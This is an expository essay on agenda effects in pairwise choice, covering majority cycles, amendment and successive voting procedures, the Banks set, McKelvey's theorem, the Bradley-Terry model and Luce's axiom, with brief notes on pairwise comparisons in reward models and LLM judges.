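# Agenda effects when a choice among many options is broken into pairwise comparisons

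## How choosing two at a time can change the result

People often settle a choice among many options by comparing them two at a time. A legislature votes between a bill and an amended version of it, a tournament eliminates one player after each match, and a rater reads two answers and marks the better one. The agenda is the rule that determines which pairs are compared and in what order. An agenda effect is a change in the final choice or ranking that occurs when the agenda changes but the options and judges stay the same.

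Three voters and three options are enough to produce a majority cycle. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. By the same margin, B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2, and C beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3. These results form a cycle, so the group has no orderly ranking even though each voter does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with these rankings and credits the discovery to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

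Suppose the group votes on one pair, drops the loser and puts the winner against the remaining option. It can do this in three ways, depending on which pair it votes on first.

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first pair always wins, so whoever chooses that pair decides the winner. The voters' preferences are the same in every row.

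The group would not see the cycle from its votes. If it follows the top row, it records two results, A over B and C over A, which look like the ranking C, A, B. It never votes on B against C, where B would have won. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) makes the general point in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that voting by elimination leaves most pairs untested, so it cannot reveal that a cycle exists.

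The table assumes sincere voting, in which each voter backs the option they prefer in each pair. Foresighted voters also consider what each result would lead to in later votes. Suppose the agenda opens with A against B. Voter 1 likes A best, but A would then lose to C, which voter 1 likes least, while B would beat C. Voter 1 therefore does better by voting for B in the first vote, and B wins. By the same reasoning, C wins when B meets C first, and A wins when A meets C first. Foresight changes which voters benefit from each agenda, but the three agendas still produce three different winners.

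### Agendas and the number of comparisons

The table uses the amendment procedure, in which two options meet, the winner meets the next option, and so on until none is left. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists the US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland among the procedure's users. A knockout bracket, as used in tennis tournaments, instead pairs off the options in rounds and eliminates each loser. The two procedures are the same with three options, because one option has to sit out the first round, but they can differ with four or more.

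A procedure that eliminates one option in each comparison needs n − 1 comparisons for n options, because all but one must go. A round robin compares every option with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With 16 options, that is 15 comparisons for elimination and 120 for a round robin; with 100 options, it is 99 and 4,950. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) cites this saving as a reason organisers like knockouts, but says a clear drawback is that the winner can depend heavily on the bracket. Sixteen options can be arranged in a bracket in about 639 million different ways.

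The two elimination procedures also differ in how many comparisons an option must win to be chosen. In a full bracket of 16, every option must win four. Under the amendment procedure, the last option to enter must win one, while the first two must each win fifteen.

The order of comparisons in a round robin doesn't affect the results, as long as each comparison comes out the same whenever it takes place. But someone still has to pick a winner from those results. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) treats this step as a rule that takes the results of all the matches and returns a winner or a lottery over winners. In the three-voter case, each option has one win and one loss, so counting wins gives a three-way tie, and the choice depends entirely on how the rule breaks it.

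### Why a Condorcet winner survives

The majority relation records which option wins the majority vote in each pair. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner.

The three-voter cycle has no Condorcet winner. If a fourth option, D, is added and all three voters rank it second, their rankings become ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D beats A with the votes of 2 and 3, B with those of 1 and 3, and C with those of 1 and 2, so it is a Condorcet winner although no voter ranks it first. (Miller uses a profile of this form.) A, B and C still form a cycle, but it no longer affects the outcome. D beats the first option it meets and every option that comes later, so the order of voting changes only which options D faces.

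This argument works because the options are compared in pairs. Many continental European parliaments instead use the successive procedure, which considers the options one by one and accepts the first that a majority prefers to all the remaining ones. If D comes up first, it fails because no voter prefers it to all of A, B and C. A fails next, and B then wins by beating C. Bredereck and colleagues note that the successive procedure guarantees a Condorcet winner's victory only when it is in one of the last two places on the agenda.

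The argument also assumes that voters are sincere and that no comparison gives the wrong result. An option that beats each rival only most of the time must win every comparison it enters to be chosen, and the agenda determines how many it enters.

### Two conditions with the same name

Two quite different requirements go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and discussions of agenda effects run them together easily.

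In the theory of voting, the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how the voters rank those two. The set of options stays the same while the voters' rankings vary. Suppose the original three voters switched to BAC, CAB and BCA. Each would still order A and C as before, so under a rule that meets Arrow's condition, the collective ranking of A and C must also stay the same.

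Pairwise majority voting compares two options using only how voters rank those two. Under the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each ballot and adds them up, the result can also depend on where voters rank the other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with fifteen voters and four options in which z leads x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves x above y and z below w, without changing the order of x and z, and x now leads by 52 to 51.

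Arrow's condition does not prevent agenda effects. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every requirement of Arrow's impossibility theorem except one, that the collective result always be an ordering and never a cycle. The majority choices of the three voters formed such a cycle.

The psychologist Duncan Luce's independence condition, from 1959, concerns a single chooser whose choices are partly random. It requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose someone picks A over B 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and C then joins the menu. A and B may both be chosen less often, but the odds between them must stay at 3 to 2. Shares of 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C would satisfy the condition, while 25%, 25% and 50% would violate it. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives the corresponding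 rule, in which each option has a positive value and the chance of choosing it is its value divided by the sum of the values on offer.

Arrow and Luce both contributed to the confusion between their conditions. To motivate his, Arrow described an election in which a candidate dies after the poll. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the natural reading of that story is that an option disappears while voters' preferences stay the same, which is not what his condition is about. Luce called his own axiom a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) partly supports that description, but for a different condition of Arrow's, which concerns consistent choice rather than voting and requires that adding options the chooser would not pick leaves the choice unchanged. The paper proves that Luce's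 axiom is equivalent to this requirement plus a consistent way of breaking ties at random.

Path independence differs from both of these conditions. A choice method is path independent if splitting the options into groups, choosing within each group, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result however the options are split. Majority voting lacks this property in the three-voter cycle.

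### The Bradley-Terry model

When only two options are on offer, Luce's rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each option i one score, s(i), and sets the log-odds that i beats j equal to the difference of their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(j) − s(i)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A score gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring option a 60% chance, because 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 3/2, the odds that correspond to 60%.

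The gaps between scores add up, so if A scores 0.405 above B and B scores 0.405 above C, then A scores 0.81 above C and should beat it about 69% of the time. A model built this way cannot represent a cycle, because A's score cannot be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's at the same time. Fitted to the three voters' votes, the model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even contest for every pair, although every pair split two to one.

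### Cycles, random error and similarity

Three things can make the outcome depend on the agenda, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

In the three-voter case, the result depends on the agenda because the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option wins, some other option would beat it, and the agenda determines whether the two are ever compared. Repeating the votes does not help, since each would come out the same.

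A judge's choices contain random error when the judge would answer differently on another occasion. This is common in people: Gul and colleagues cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not repeat their choice when they saw the same set of options again. Suppose A has a Bradley-Terry score 0.405 above both B and C, so there is no cycle and A is the best option. If A sits out the first comparison, it needs one win and has a 60% chance of being the final choice. If A takes part in the first comparison, it needs two wins and its chance falls to 36%. Repeating each comparison with fresh judgements and taking the majority narrows that difference.

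Similarity can affect the result when some options are clones, meaning copies or near-copies of each other. Miller gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 60 rank the candidates L, R1, R2 and 40 rank them R1, R2, L. The two R candidates are clones, and L beats each of them by 60 votes to 40. If the organisers add up each candidate's votes across all three pairs, as the Borda count does in effect, L gets 120. R1 gets 40 against L and all 100 against R2, so it wins with 140. If the agenda leaves out the comparison between the two clones, L wins with 120 votes to 40 for each of the others. The result changes even though there is no cycle and nobody has made a mistake. Similar options can also violate Luce's condition, as the economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960.

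A few results may not be enough to tell which cause is at work. If A, B and C are equally good and the judge in effect tosses a coin for each pair, the three results will form a cycle one time in four. A cycle in the results is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in the judge's preferences unless someone repeats the comparisons.

### Where people choose by pairs

Committees and legislatures are the classic example of choosing by pairwise votes. Bredereck and colleagues count 1,030 votes to amend or approve bills in the 112th US Congress alone. Developers of language models also use pairwise comparisons. They commonly show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula as the training objective. The reward model can score any response, and its scores guide further training of the language model.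 Public model leaderboards ask visitors to vote between two models' answers and compute a ranking from the votes, often with the same formula. In many evaluations, an LLM judge, a large language model asked which of two or more answers is better, now replaces the human voter. Each comparison requires another call to the model, so developers have a reason to prefer a knockout to a round robin, which needs more comparisons.

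## Theorems on which options an agenda can elect

The classic theorems on agendas cover only cycles, not random error, because they assume that every pairwise vote has one fixed result. They show which options a chair could get elected by choosing the order of the votes. Those options depend heavily on whether the voters look ahead.

### Path independence requires a ranking

The economist Charles Plott (1973) studied path independence, under which splitting up a choice makes no difference to the result. Write C(S) for what a rule chooses from a set of options S. The condition is then that, for any two sets A and B,

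C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

A rule that always picks exactly one option can meet this condition only if it always picks the highest-ranked available option in some fixed ranking. Suppose the rule picks x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. If the three options are split into {x} and {y, z}, y is chosen from the pair and then loses to x, so the rule must pick x from all three. If they are split into {x, y} and {z}, x is chosen from the pair and then faces z. The final choice must again be x, so the rule must pick x over z. The pairwise choices therefore never cycle, so they form a ranking. The rule must also pick the top-ranked option from any larger set, because when that option is separated from the rest, it beats whichever option is chosen from them.

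This argument fails at the last step when there is a majority cycle, because z beats x. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, concludes more generally that if a rule follows the majority on every pair and is path independent, the majority relation must be a ranking for every possible set of voters. It isn't, because some sets of voters produce cycles.

Rules that may return several options can more easily be path independent. For example, a rule that discards an option only when every voter prefers some other option on offer is path independent. But it may discard very little, and somebody still has to choose from what remains.

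### An option that every voter likes less than another

An agenda with just four options can elect one of them even though every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, d from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them b, c, d, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, d, a, b. All three prefer c to d. In the other five pairs, each decided two to one, a beats b, b beats c and d, and c and d beat a.

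Suppose the group uses the amendment procedure, starting with b against c, then bringing in a, and then d. If the voters are sincere, b beats c, a beats b, and d beats a. So d wins, although every voter prefers c to d. The group never compares c with d, because c loses to b before d comes in. Of the twelve such agendas for four options, only this one elects d.

Foresighted voters reason backward from the last vote of the same agenda. In that vote everyone has reason to vote for the option they prefer, so a would lose to d, while b or c would beat d. Supporting a in the second vote therefore amounts to supporting d. If b won the first vote, the second is in effect a choice between b and d, and a majority supports b. If c won, the choice is between c and d, and everyone supports c. The first vote is therefore a straight contest between b and c, which b wins, and the group goes on to elect b.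 In the second vote, voter 1 has to vote against a, their favourite, because a would then lose to d, their last choice.

Working through all twelve agendas in both ways gives a simple pattern.

| Last option to enter | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are foresighted |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | c |
| b | b | a |
| c | b or c | b |
| d | b, c or d | b |

Late entry helps an option when voters are sincere, since it has fewer votes to win. With foresighted voters, the last option to enter never wins in this example. In general, under the amendment procedure, foresighted voters elect the last option to enter only if it is a Condorcet winner. The same condition applies to both options in the opening vote when voters are sincere. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, describe the two kinds of voting as mirror images, one embodying "memory" and the other "foresight".

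The difference matters in practice because legislatures that follow English-style parliamentary rules usually vote on the status quo last. When voters are sincere, the status quo has to beat only the option that survives the earlier votes, whereas foresighted voters keep it only if no rival on the agenda would beat it.

### Sincere voting reaches the whole top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. In the four-option example, it contains all four options, since a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a.

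Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, proved that when voters are sincere, the amendment procedure can elect any member of the top cycle and no other option. An option outside the top cycle cannot win because every member of the top cycle enters the agenda at some point. Once one has entered, the survivor of each vote belongs to the top cycle, since no outsider can beat a member.

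For the other half, the chair needs an agenda that elects a given member of the top cycle. If the top cycle has more than one member, it contains a cycle that passes through all of them. The chair lists the members in the order of this cycle, starting with the favoured option, so that each option beats the next one on the list. The agenda starts with any options outside the top cycle, then brings in the members from the bottom of the list to the top. Each new member beats the survivor it meets, so the favoured option, which comes in last, wins. To elect d, the list is d, a, b, c, and reading it from the bottom gives the agenda above.

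Under the theorem, an agenda can elect an option even when every committee member prefers the same alternative to it. The top cycle depends only on chains of majority wins, and a chain can lead to d even though every member prefers c to d.

### Foresight narrows the choice to the Banks set

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, identified exactly which options the amendment procedure can elect when voters are foresighted. Banks assumed that the number of voters is odd and their preferences are strict, so that no vote ends in a tie, and that everyone can predict how the others will vote.

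It uses a quick way of solving an agenda, which Banks credits to Shepsle and Weingast. The method builds a list, starting with the option that enters last and working backwards through the agenda. An option joins the list if it beats everything already there, and the last option to join is the winner. In the example, the list starts with d. Next comes a, which is skipped because it loses to d. Then c joins because it beats d, and b joins because it beats both c and d. The winner is b, as before. Skipping a makes sense because voters know that a would lose later and treat it as a stand-in for whatever would replace it.

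The finished list is a chain, meaning that every option in it beats all the options that joined earlier. No option outside the chain beats every member, because each skipped option lost to something on the list. Banks's theorem is that an option can win under some agenda if and only if it heads a chain and no outside option beats every member of that chain. To make such an option win, the chair puts the chain's members at the end of the agenda, with the weakest last, and all the other options earlier. Each of the other options loses to some member of the chain, so foresighted voters disregard it.

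Later authors call the options that pass this test the Banks set. In the example it contains a, b and c. The chain with a above b qualifies, since neither c nor d beats both. The chain b, c, d and the chain c, d, a also qualify. Option d is excluded because any chain it heads can contain only d and a, and c beats both.

Option d fails because c covers it. An option x covers an option y if x beats y and every option that y beats. Here c beats d and also beats a, the only option that d beats. A covered option can never win when voters are foresighted, because any chain it heads consists of itself and options it beats, and the covering option beats them all. If every voter prefers c to d, then c always covers d, because anyone who prefers d to some third option also prefers c to that option, so c beats every option that d beats. A foresighted committee using the amendment procedure therefore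 never makes the mistake that sincere voters made above.

An uncovered option may still lose under every agenda. Banks gives a nine-option case in which six options are uncovered but only five can win. Reversing one majority among three of the weakest options lets the sixth win too, although the set of uncovered options stays the same. So the chair's power can depend on comparisons between options that cannot win under any agenda.

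The chair also keeps a good deal of influence when voters are foresighted. Without a Condorcet winner, the Banks set has at least three members, and Miller, Grofman and Feld show in *Structure of the Banks set* that its members always form a cycle. So whatever foresighted voters elect in that case, a different agenda would have led them to elect something a majority prefers to it.

If there is always a Condorcet winner, the chair has no influence, but Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, find that this has the drawback of making lobbying safer for interest groups. They model a committee that picks a policy repeatedly and revises its opinion only of the policies it has tried. Suppose it would have picked policy 2, but an interest group forces through policy 1 instead. With a Condorcet winner guaranteed, policy 2 still beats every other untried policy, so the committee's next choice has to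 be policy 1 or policy 2. The group's intervention therefore can't lead the committee to a third policy, and over any stretch of time it never reduces the number of periods in which the committee adopts policy 1. Where the agenda does matter, the same intervention can backfire.

### McKelvey's theorem

The top cycle may be small when there are few options, but it tends to include every option when the options are all the points in a policy space. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that policies vary along at least two dimensions, such as the level of taxes and the level of defence spending. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies nearer to it. Voters are sincere, and the chair may propose any point at any time. If no point is a Condorcet winner, as is usual in two or more dimensions, a finite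 series of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

For example, suppose three voters' ideal points are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each two units from the centre, and the current policy is at the centre. Reflecting the current policy across the line through two of the ideal points gives a point exactly as far from both voters as the current policy is. A proposal just short of that point is slightly closer to both, so those two voters vote for it. Repeating the move with the other pairs of voters, going around the triangle, puts the policy about 2, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and 8.7 units from the centre after successive votes. A majority supports each step, but all three voters would prefer the original policy to the final one.

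McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, weakened the assumption that voters have ideal points with circular indifference curves around them. If preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally, agendas can still reach virtually any point, including points that everyone ranks below some other point.

These results, which political scientists often cite, show that whoever controls the agenda controls the outcome, but their assumptions are demanding, and relaxing any one of them changes the conclusion. For example, if the chair announces the five proposals in advance to foresighted voters, the most distant proposal cannot win. It enters last, so it would have to beat all the others, and it loses unanimously to the centre. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) let the agenda arise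 from the proposals that participants choose to make. Under the amendment procedure, their equilibrium outcomes are again the Banks set.

Even with sincere voters, moving away from the centre is harder than moving towards it. In the triangle, getting 8.7 units out takes five carefully placed proposals, while returning takes a single vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that this pull towards the centre is general, and conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a path exists, but not that anyone would find it or that a committee would sit through it.

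Institutional rules can also restrict which proposals can be made. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers committees that vote on one dimension at a time. If the base of the triangle is horizontal and the group votes separately on horizontal and vertical position, it will settle at the midpoint of the base, which matches the middle voter's preference on each dimension. The order of the two votes doesn't affect the outcome, but rotating the dimensions by 120 degrees moves it to another side. Such a rule therefore limits the power of the person who orders the votes, but someone who can define the issues may still have considerable influence.

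### Agendas other than the amendment procedure

How much foresight protects voters also depends on the form of the agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that the reassuring results covered only amendment agendas, while committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other forms. When they allowed every form that common parliamentary practice permits, they found that the chair had more influence, even when voters had foresight.

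The problem arises in the four-option example under the successive procedure, which takes options one at a time. The group votes first on whether to accept d. If it refuses, it votes on a, and if it refuses that too, it chooses between b and c. Foresighted voters know that b would beat c, so refusing a means getting b. Since a beats b, they would accept a. Refusing d therefore means getting a, and since d beats a, they accept d. Voters with perfect foresight thus elect d, even though all of them rank it below c. Horan credits Miller with the general result that foresighted voting under this procedure leads to the top cycle rather than to the narrower Banks set.

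Horan's own theorems cover simple agendas, a broad family that includes both procedures. An agenda is simple if it meets two conditions. The next question may depend only on which options are still possible, not on how the group got there. And once a vote puts some options at risk, the group must settle matters among those before it tests the options that were safe. Most legislative agendas appear to meet both conditions. An exception is the way the US Congress sometimes handles a bill and a substitute bill in parallel, with amendments to each.

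Horan then asks which decision rules foresighted voting on simple agendas can produce, where a decision rule gives an outcome for every set of voter preferences and every set of available options. Two conditions turn out to be necessary and sufficient:

- There is at least one way of splitting any set of options into two subsets, possibly overlapping but neither containing the other, so that the outcome is always the majority's choice between the outcomes from the two subsets.
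- Removing an option that loses to every other option never changes the outcome.

The splitting condition is a weak form of path independence. Plott's version requires every split to give the same result, whereas a simple agenda needs only one split that works, and choosing an agenda in effect means choosing that split. In the agenda that puts b against c, then the winner against a, then the remaining option against d, the opening vote splits the options into {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. Foresighted voters would elect b from the first subset and c from the second, and b beats c, so this split gives b, the option the agenda elects. If the options are split into {a, b} and {c, d} instead, the winners are a and c, and c beats a, so this split gives a different result from the agenda.

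Exactly one simple agenda produces each decision rule that meets the two conditions, and Horan shows how to recover that agenda from the rule's choices in three-option cycles. An observer could therefore, in principle, reconstruct a committee's procedure from its decisions in those cycles. If every majority relation were a ranking, all agendas would elect the same option, and an observer could not tell from the results which agenda was used.

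Horan also finds that agendas differ in which options they put at a disadvantage. A procedure marginalises an option if that option wins only when it is a Condorcet winner. Among three or more options, the amendment procedure marginalises one and the successive procedure marginalises two. No agenda with more than two options can treat them all alike. Under a simple agenda, if the winning option gains support and nothing else changes, it still wins. This does not hold for some other agendas. Horan constructs one with five options in which the winner gains a majority over a rival it used to lose to, and the committee then elects a different option.

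### A chair who orders votes to build a ranking

Some committees need a full ranking, not just a winner. A hiring committee, for example, may want to know whom to approach if its first choice declines. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a chair who chooses each pair to put to a vote after seeing the earlier results. Once the committee has placed x above y and y above z, x is ranked above z without a vote. The chair has a preferred order but doesn't know how the committee members will vote. The committee must give the same answer on a pair no matter when the chair puts it to a vote.

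A ranking can result exactly when each option in it beats the one directly below. If the majority relation contains no cycle, only one ranking meets this condition, so the chair has no influence. With cycles, more than one ranking can result. In the four-option example, five of the 24 possible rankings meet the condition, and one of them puts d at the top.

Curello and Sinander prove that a chair who doesn't know the majorities can still avoid choices that look like mistakes afterwards. The chair can do this with insertion sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. The first vote is between the chair's two least favourite options. The third least favourite then faces the top option in the ranking so far. If it loses, it faces the next one down, and so on until it wins or reaches the bottom. The chair inserts the remaining options in the same way, ending with the favourite.

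Without d, the example is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A chair who prefers the order a, b, c begins with b against c, and b wins. Following insertion sort, the chair next puts a against b, and a wins, so the final ranking is a, b, c, as the chair wanted. The committee would have placed c above a, but it never votes on that pair. If the chair had put a against c after the first vote, c would have won and the ranking would have been b, c, a, with the chair's favourite last. Curello and Sinander call this error missing an opportunity.

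The opposite error, taking a risk, can arise when the opening vote goes against the chair's wishes. Suppose the chair prefers a to c and c to b, but b again beats c. Insertion sort then puts a against b, the current leader, and a wins, which gives the ranking a, b, c. If the chair had put a against c instead, a would have lost and been ranked below b as well as c, although a majority prefers a to b. The methods that never give the chair cause for regret are exactly those that avoid both errors.

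Insertion sort works because it ranks x above y whenever the chair and the majority both prefer x to y. When x enters, y is already in the ranking, and x is compared with the ranked options from the top down. Either x beats an option above y and is placed above both, or it reaches y and wins the vote. Any other ranking the chair could have obtained must contain two adjacent options in the opposite order from the chair's result. The majority must support that opposite order, since a vote determines the order of adjacent options. If the chair supported it too, insertion sort would have produced it. The other ranking therefore goes against the chair's preference on at least that pair, so it cannot be an improvement on every count.

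This guarantee only rules out a ranking that is better for the chair on some pairs and worse on none, so a chair who cares much more about some pairs than others might still prefer a different result. Insertion sort prioritises the position of the chair's favourite, then that of the second favourite, and so on. It also produces the same ranking as running the amendment procedure repeatedly, with the chair's favourite entering last each time and each winner taking the next place.

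Curello and Sinander remark that the committee could just as well be a single leader with inconsistent judgement, and the chair a crafty adviser who decides which comparisons to put to the leader. Their proofs use only the results of the pairwise comparisons, not the votes behind them, and so does the proof of the top-cycle theorem for sincere voters. Any judge whose answers cycle is therefore open to the same manipulation, whether the judge is a legislature, a person or an LLM sorting a list of answers. An arbitrary starting order can have the same effect as a calculated one. The theorems do require the judge to give the same answer to the same pair every time, which a judge who makes random errors does not do.

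### How hard it is to find a favourable agenda

A chair who wants to exploit a cycle can easily find an agenda that works when voters are sincere and the amendment procedure is used, even though 16 options allow about ten trillion agendas. If an arrow is drawn from each option to every option it beats, the chair's favourite can win exactly when a path of arrows leads from it to every other option. To build the agenda, the chair counts the steps from the favourite to each option and enters the most distant options first. At each stage, some option one step closer beats the current survivor, and the favourite enters last and beats whatever is left. A computer needs only the results of the 120 pairwise contests. Yang (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time for both the amendment and the successive procedure, which means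 that the work grows only moderately with the number of options and voters. For foresighted voters, Banks knew of no simple way to identify the whole set of possible winners.

A balanced bracket, in which every option must win the same number of contests to be elected, restricts the chair much more. In the four-option example, an option must win twice, but a and d each beat only one option, so no balanced bracket can elect them. Of the three possible brackets, two elect b and one elects c. With more options, a path of arrows is not enough, because the options that the favourite can't beat must knock each other out in the right rounds. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2008) cites a proof that deciding whether a balanced bracket can elect a given option is NP-hard when the majority relation carries weights. No known method for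 such problems avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

Pini and colleagues themselves study what happens when the chair knows only part of the voters' preferences and some votes carry more weight than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. Their results depend on the exact question:

| Question about an option | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does it win under every agenda, however the voters complete their rankings? | Easy |
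| Can the voters complete their rankings so that it wins under every agenda? | Easy |
| Is there some completion and some agenda with which it wins? | NP-complete, even with three options |
| Is there a winning agenda for every completion? | Left open |

The two easy questions are easy because an option wins under every agenda exactly when it is a Condorcet winner, which can be checked pair by pair. The hard question is at least as difficult as deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Every answer in the table also holds for balanced brackets.

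Yang's survey lists a result by Bredereck and colleagues that it is hard to determine whether an option is certain to win under the amendment procedure when part of the agenda may be fixed in advance. This is compatible with the result of Pini and colleagues, who leave the agenda entirely open. When part of the agenda is fixed, an option can be certain to win without being a Condorcet winner, so checking the pairs separately is no longer enough.

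Hardness in this sense gives a committee little protection, because it concerns the worst case as the numbers grow, and a chair with four options can try all twelve agendas. How often the choice of agenda would change the result depends on how often real majorities cycle, which only recorded preferences can show.

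## Theorems on a single chooser and on a judge who makes errors

Random errors can make the order of comparisons matter even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and chooses among A, B, C and D, with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. An option's strength is the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score, and its chance of winning a pair is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A therefore beats B two times in three, and beats C or D four times in five. B beats C or D two times in three, and C beats D half the time.

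| Procedure | Calculation | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure, A in the first pair | 2/3 × 4/5 × 4/5 | 43% |
| Amendment procedure, in the order C, D, B, A | 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/5 | 71% |
| Bracket, A meets B in the first round | 2/3 × 4/5 | 53% |
| Bracket, A meets C or D in the first round | 4/5 × (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/5) | 57% |
| One choice from all four under Luce's rule | 4/(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) | 50% |

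If A is in the first pair of the amendment procedure, it must beat all three rivals, so its chance of winning is 43% whether it meets B or a weaker option first. If A enters last, it needs only one win, and its chance depends on its opponent. In the order C, D, B, A, the opponent is B two times in three and otherwise C or D, so A's chance is 71%. Moving B into the first pair raises A's chance to 74%, because B must then win twice to reach A.

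In a bracket every option needs two wins, so the figures for A vary much less. A does slightly better when it is not paired with B in the first round, since B may lose before they can meet.

The agenda has a proportionally larger effect on a weak option's chance of winning. Under the amendment procedure, C wins 3% of the time from the first pair but 30% in the order A, B, D, C. Repeating the comparisons reduces the agenda's effect but doesn't remove it. If the judge settles each pair by the best of three judgements, A's chance rises from 43% to 59% when it is in the first pair and from 71% to 78% when it comes last. This narrows the gap between the two positions from 28 points to 19, but takes up to nine judgements instead of three.

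This judge can also appear to have cyclical preferences. If it compares each pair of A, B and C once, the three results form a cycle 18% of the time. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2011) studied a broader class of judges, who take one random sample of each option for every comparison and pick the option with the better sample. They proved that the chance of a cycle is never more than 8/27, or about 30%. If a judge's single comparisons of three options cycle more often than that, this kind of error can't fully explain the cycles.

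### Choosing a group first or comparing winners

A university department with many job candidates can first choose a subfield and then a candidate within it, or it can choose the best candidate in each subfield and then compare the winners. Hauser (1986), in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, calls the first method a top-down agenda and the second a bottom-up agenda. The amendment procedure and the knockout bracket are bottom-up.

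Top-down agendas don't change the choice probabilities of someone who follows Luce's rule. Hauser assumes that the chance of choosing a group is the sum of the chances its members would have in a single choice from everything. In the example, the group {A, B} has a chance of 6/8, and A then has a chance of 4/6 within it, so A's overall chance is 50%. Grouping A with C instead gives 5/8 × 4/5, which is also 50%. Hauser proves that Luce's rule is the only probabilistic rule under which no top-down agenda changes the choice probabilities.

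Bottom-up agendas do affect the outcome. When the choice is between {A, B} and {C, D}, C and D compete with their combined strength of 2, and {A, B} wins three times in four. In a bracket, C and D first face each other, and the winner advances with a strength of only 1. If A has beaten B, it wins the final four times in five. A's overall chance in the bracket is therefore 53% rather than 50%. Hauser knew of no probabilistic rule that bottom-up agendas leave unaffected. Path independence therefore fails for a judge who makes errors, even one whose preferences form a perfect ranking.

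### Debreu's objection and elimination by aspects

Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's axiom used an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold as a story about buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. Under Luce's axiom the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, so each of the three options gets one third, and the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses, but then the odds of the car over the red bus are 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

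Similarity also affects choices between two options. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) explain that a comparison between near-copies depends on the small differences between them, so the slightly better one wins by a wider margin than its record against other options would suggest. No single score per option can represent this in the Bradley-Terry model, which derives the odds between two near-copies from how each fares against everything else. A later section covers their test of this prediction on votes from a public leaderboard.

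In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model that takes similarity into account. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option remains. An aspect that all the remaining options share has no effect.

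Suppose the car's own aspects have a total weight of 9. The two buses share aspects with a weight of 6, the red bus has a further 2 of its own, and the blue bus has 1. The weights add up to 18, so the commuter starts with an aspect of the car half the time and drives. One time in three, the first aspect is one that the buses share. That eliminates the car, and the red bus then wins by odds of 2 to 1. Otherwise the first aspect belongs to just one of the buses and settles the choice. The final probabilities are:

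- car: 9/18 = 1/2
- red bus: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/18 = 1/3
- blue bus: 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/18 = 1/6

Without the blue bus, the car would get 53% and the red bus 47%. Adding the blue bus lowers the car's share by 3 points and the red bus's by 14, largely in line with Debreu's objection.

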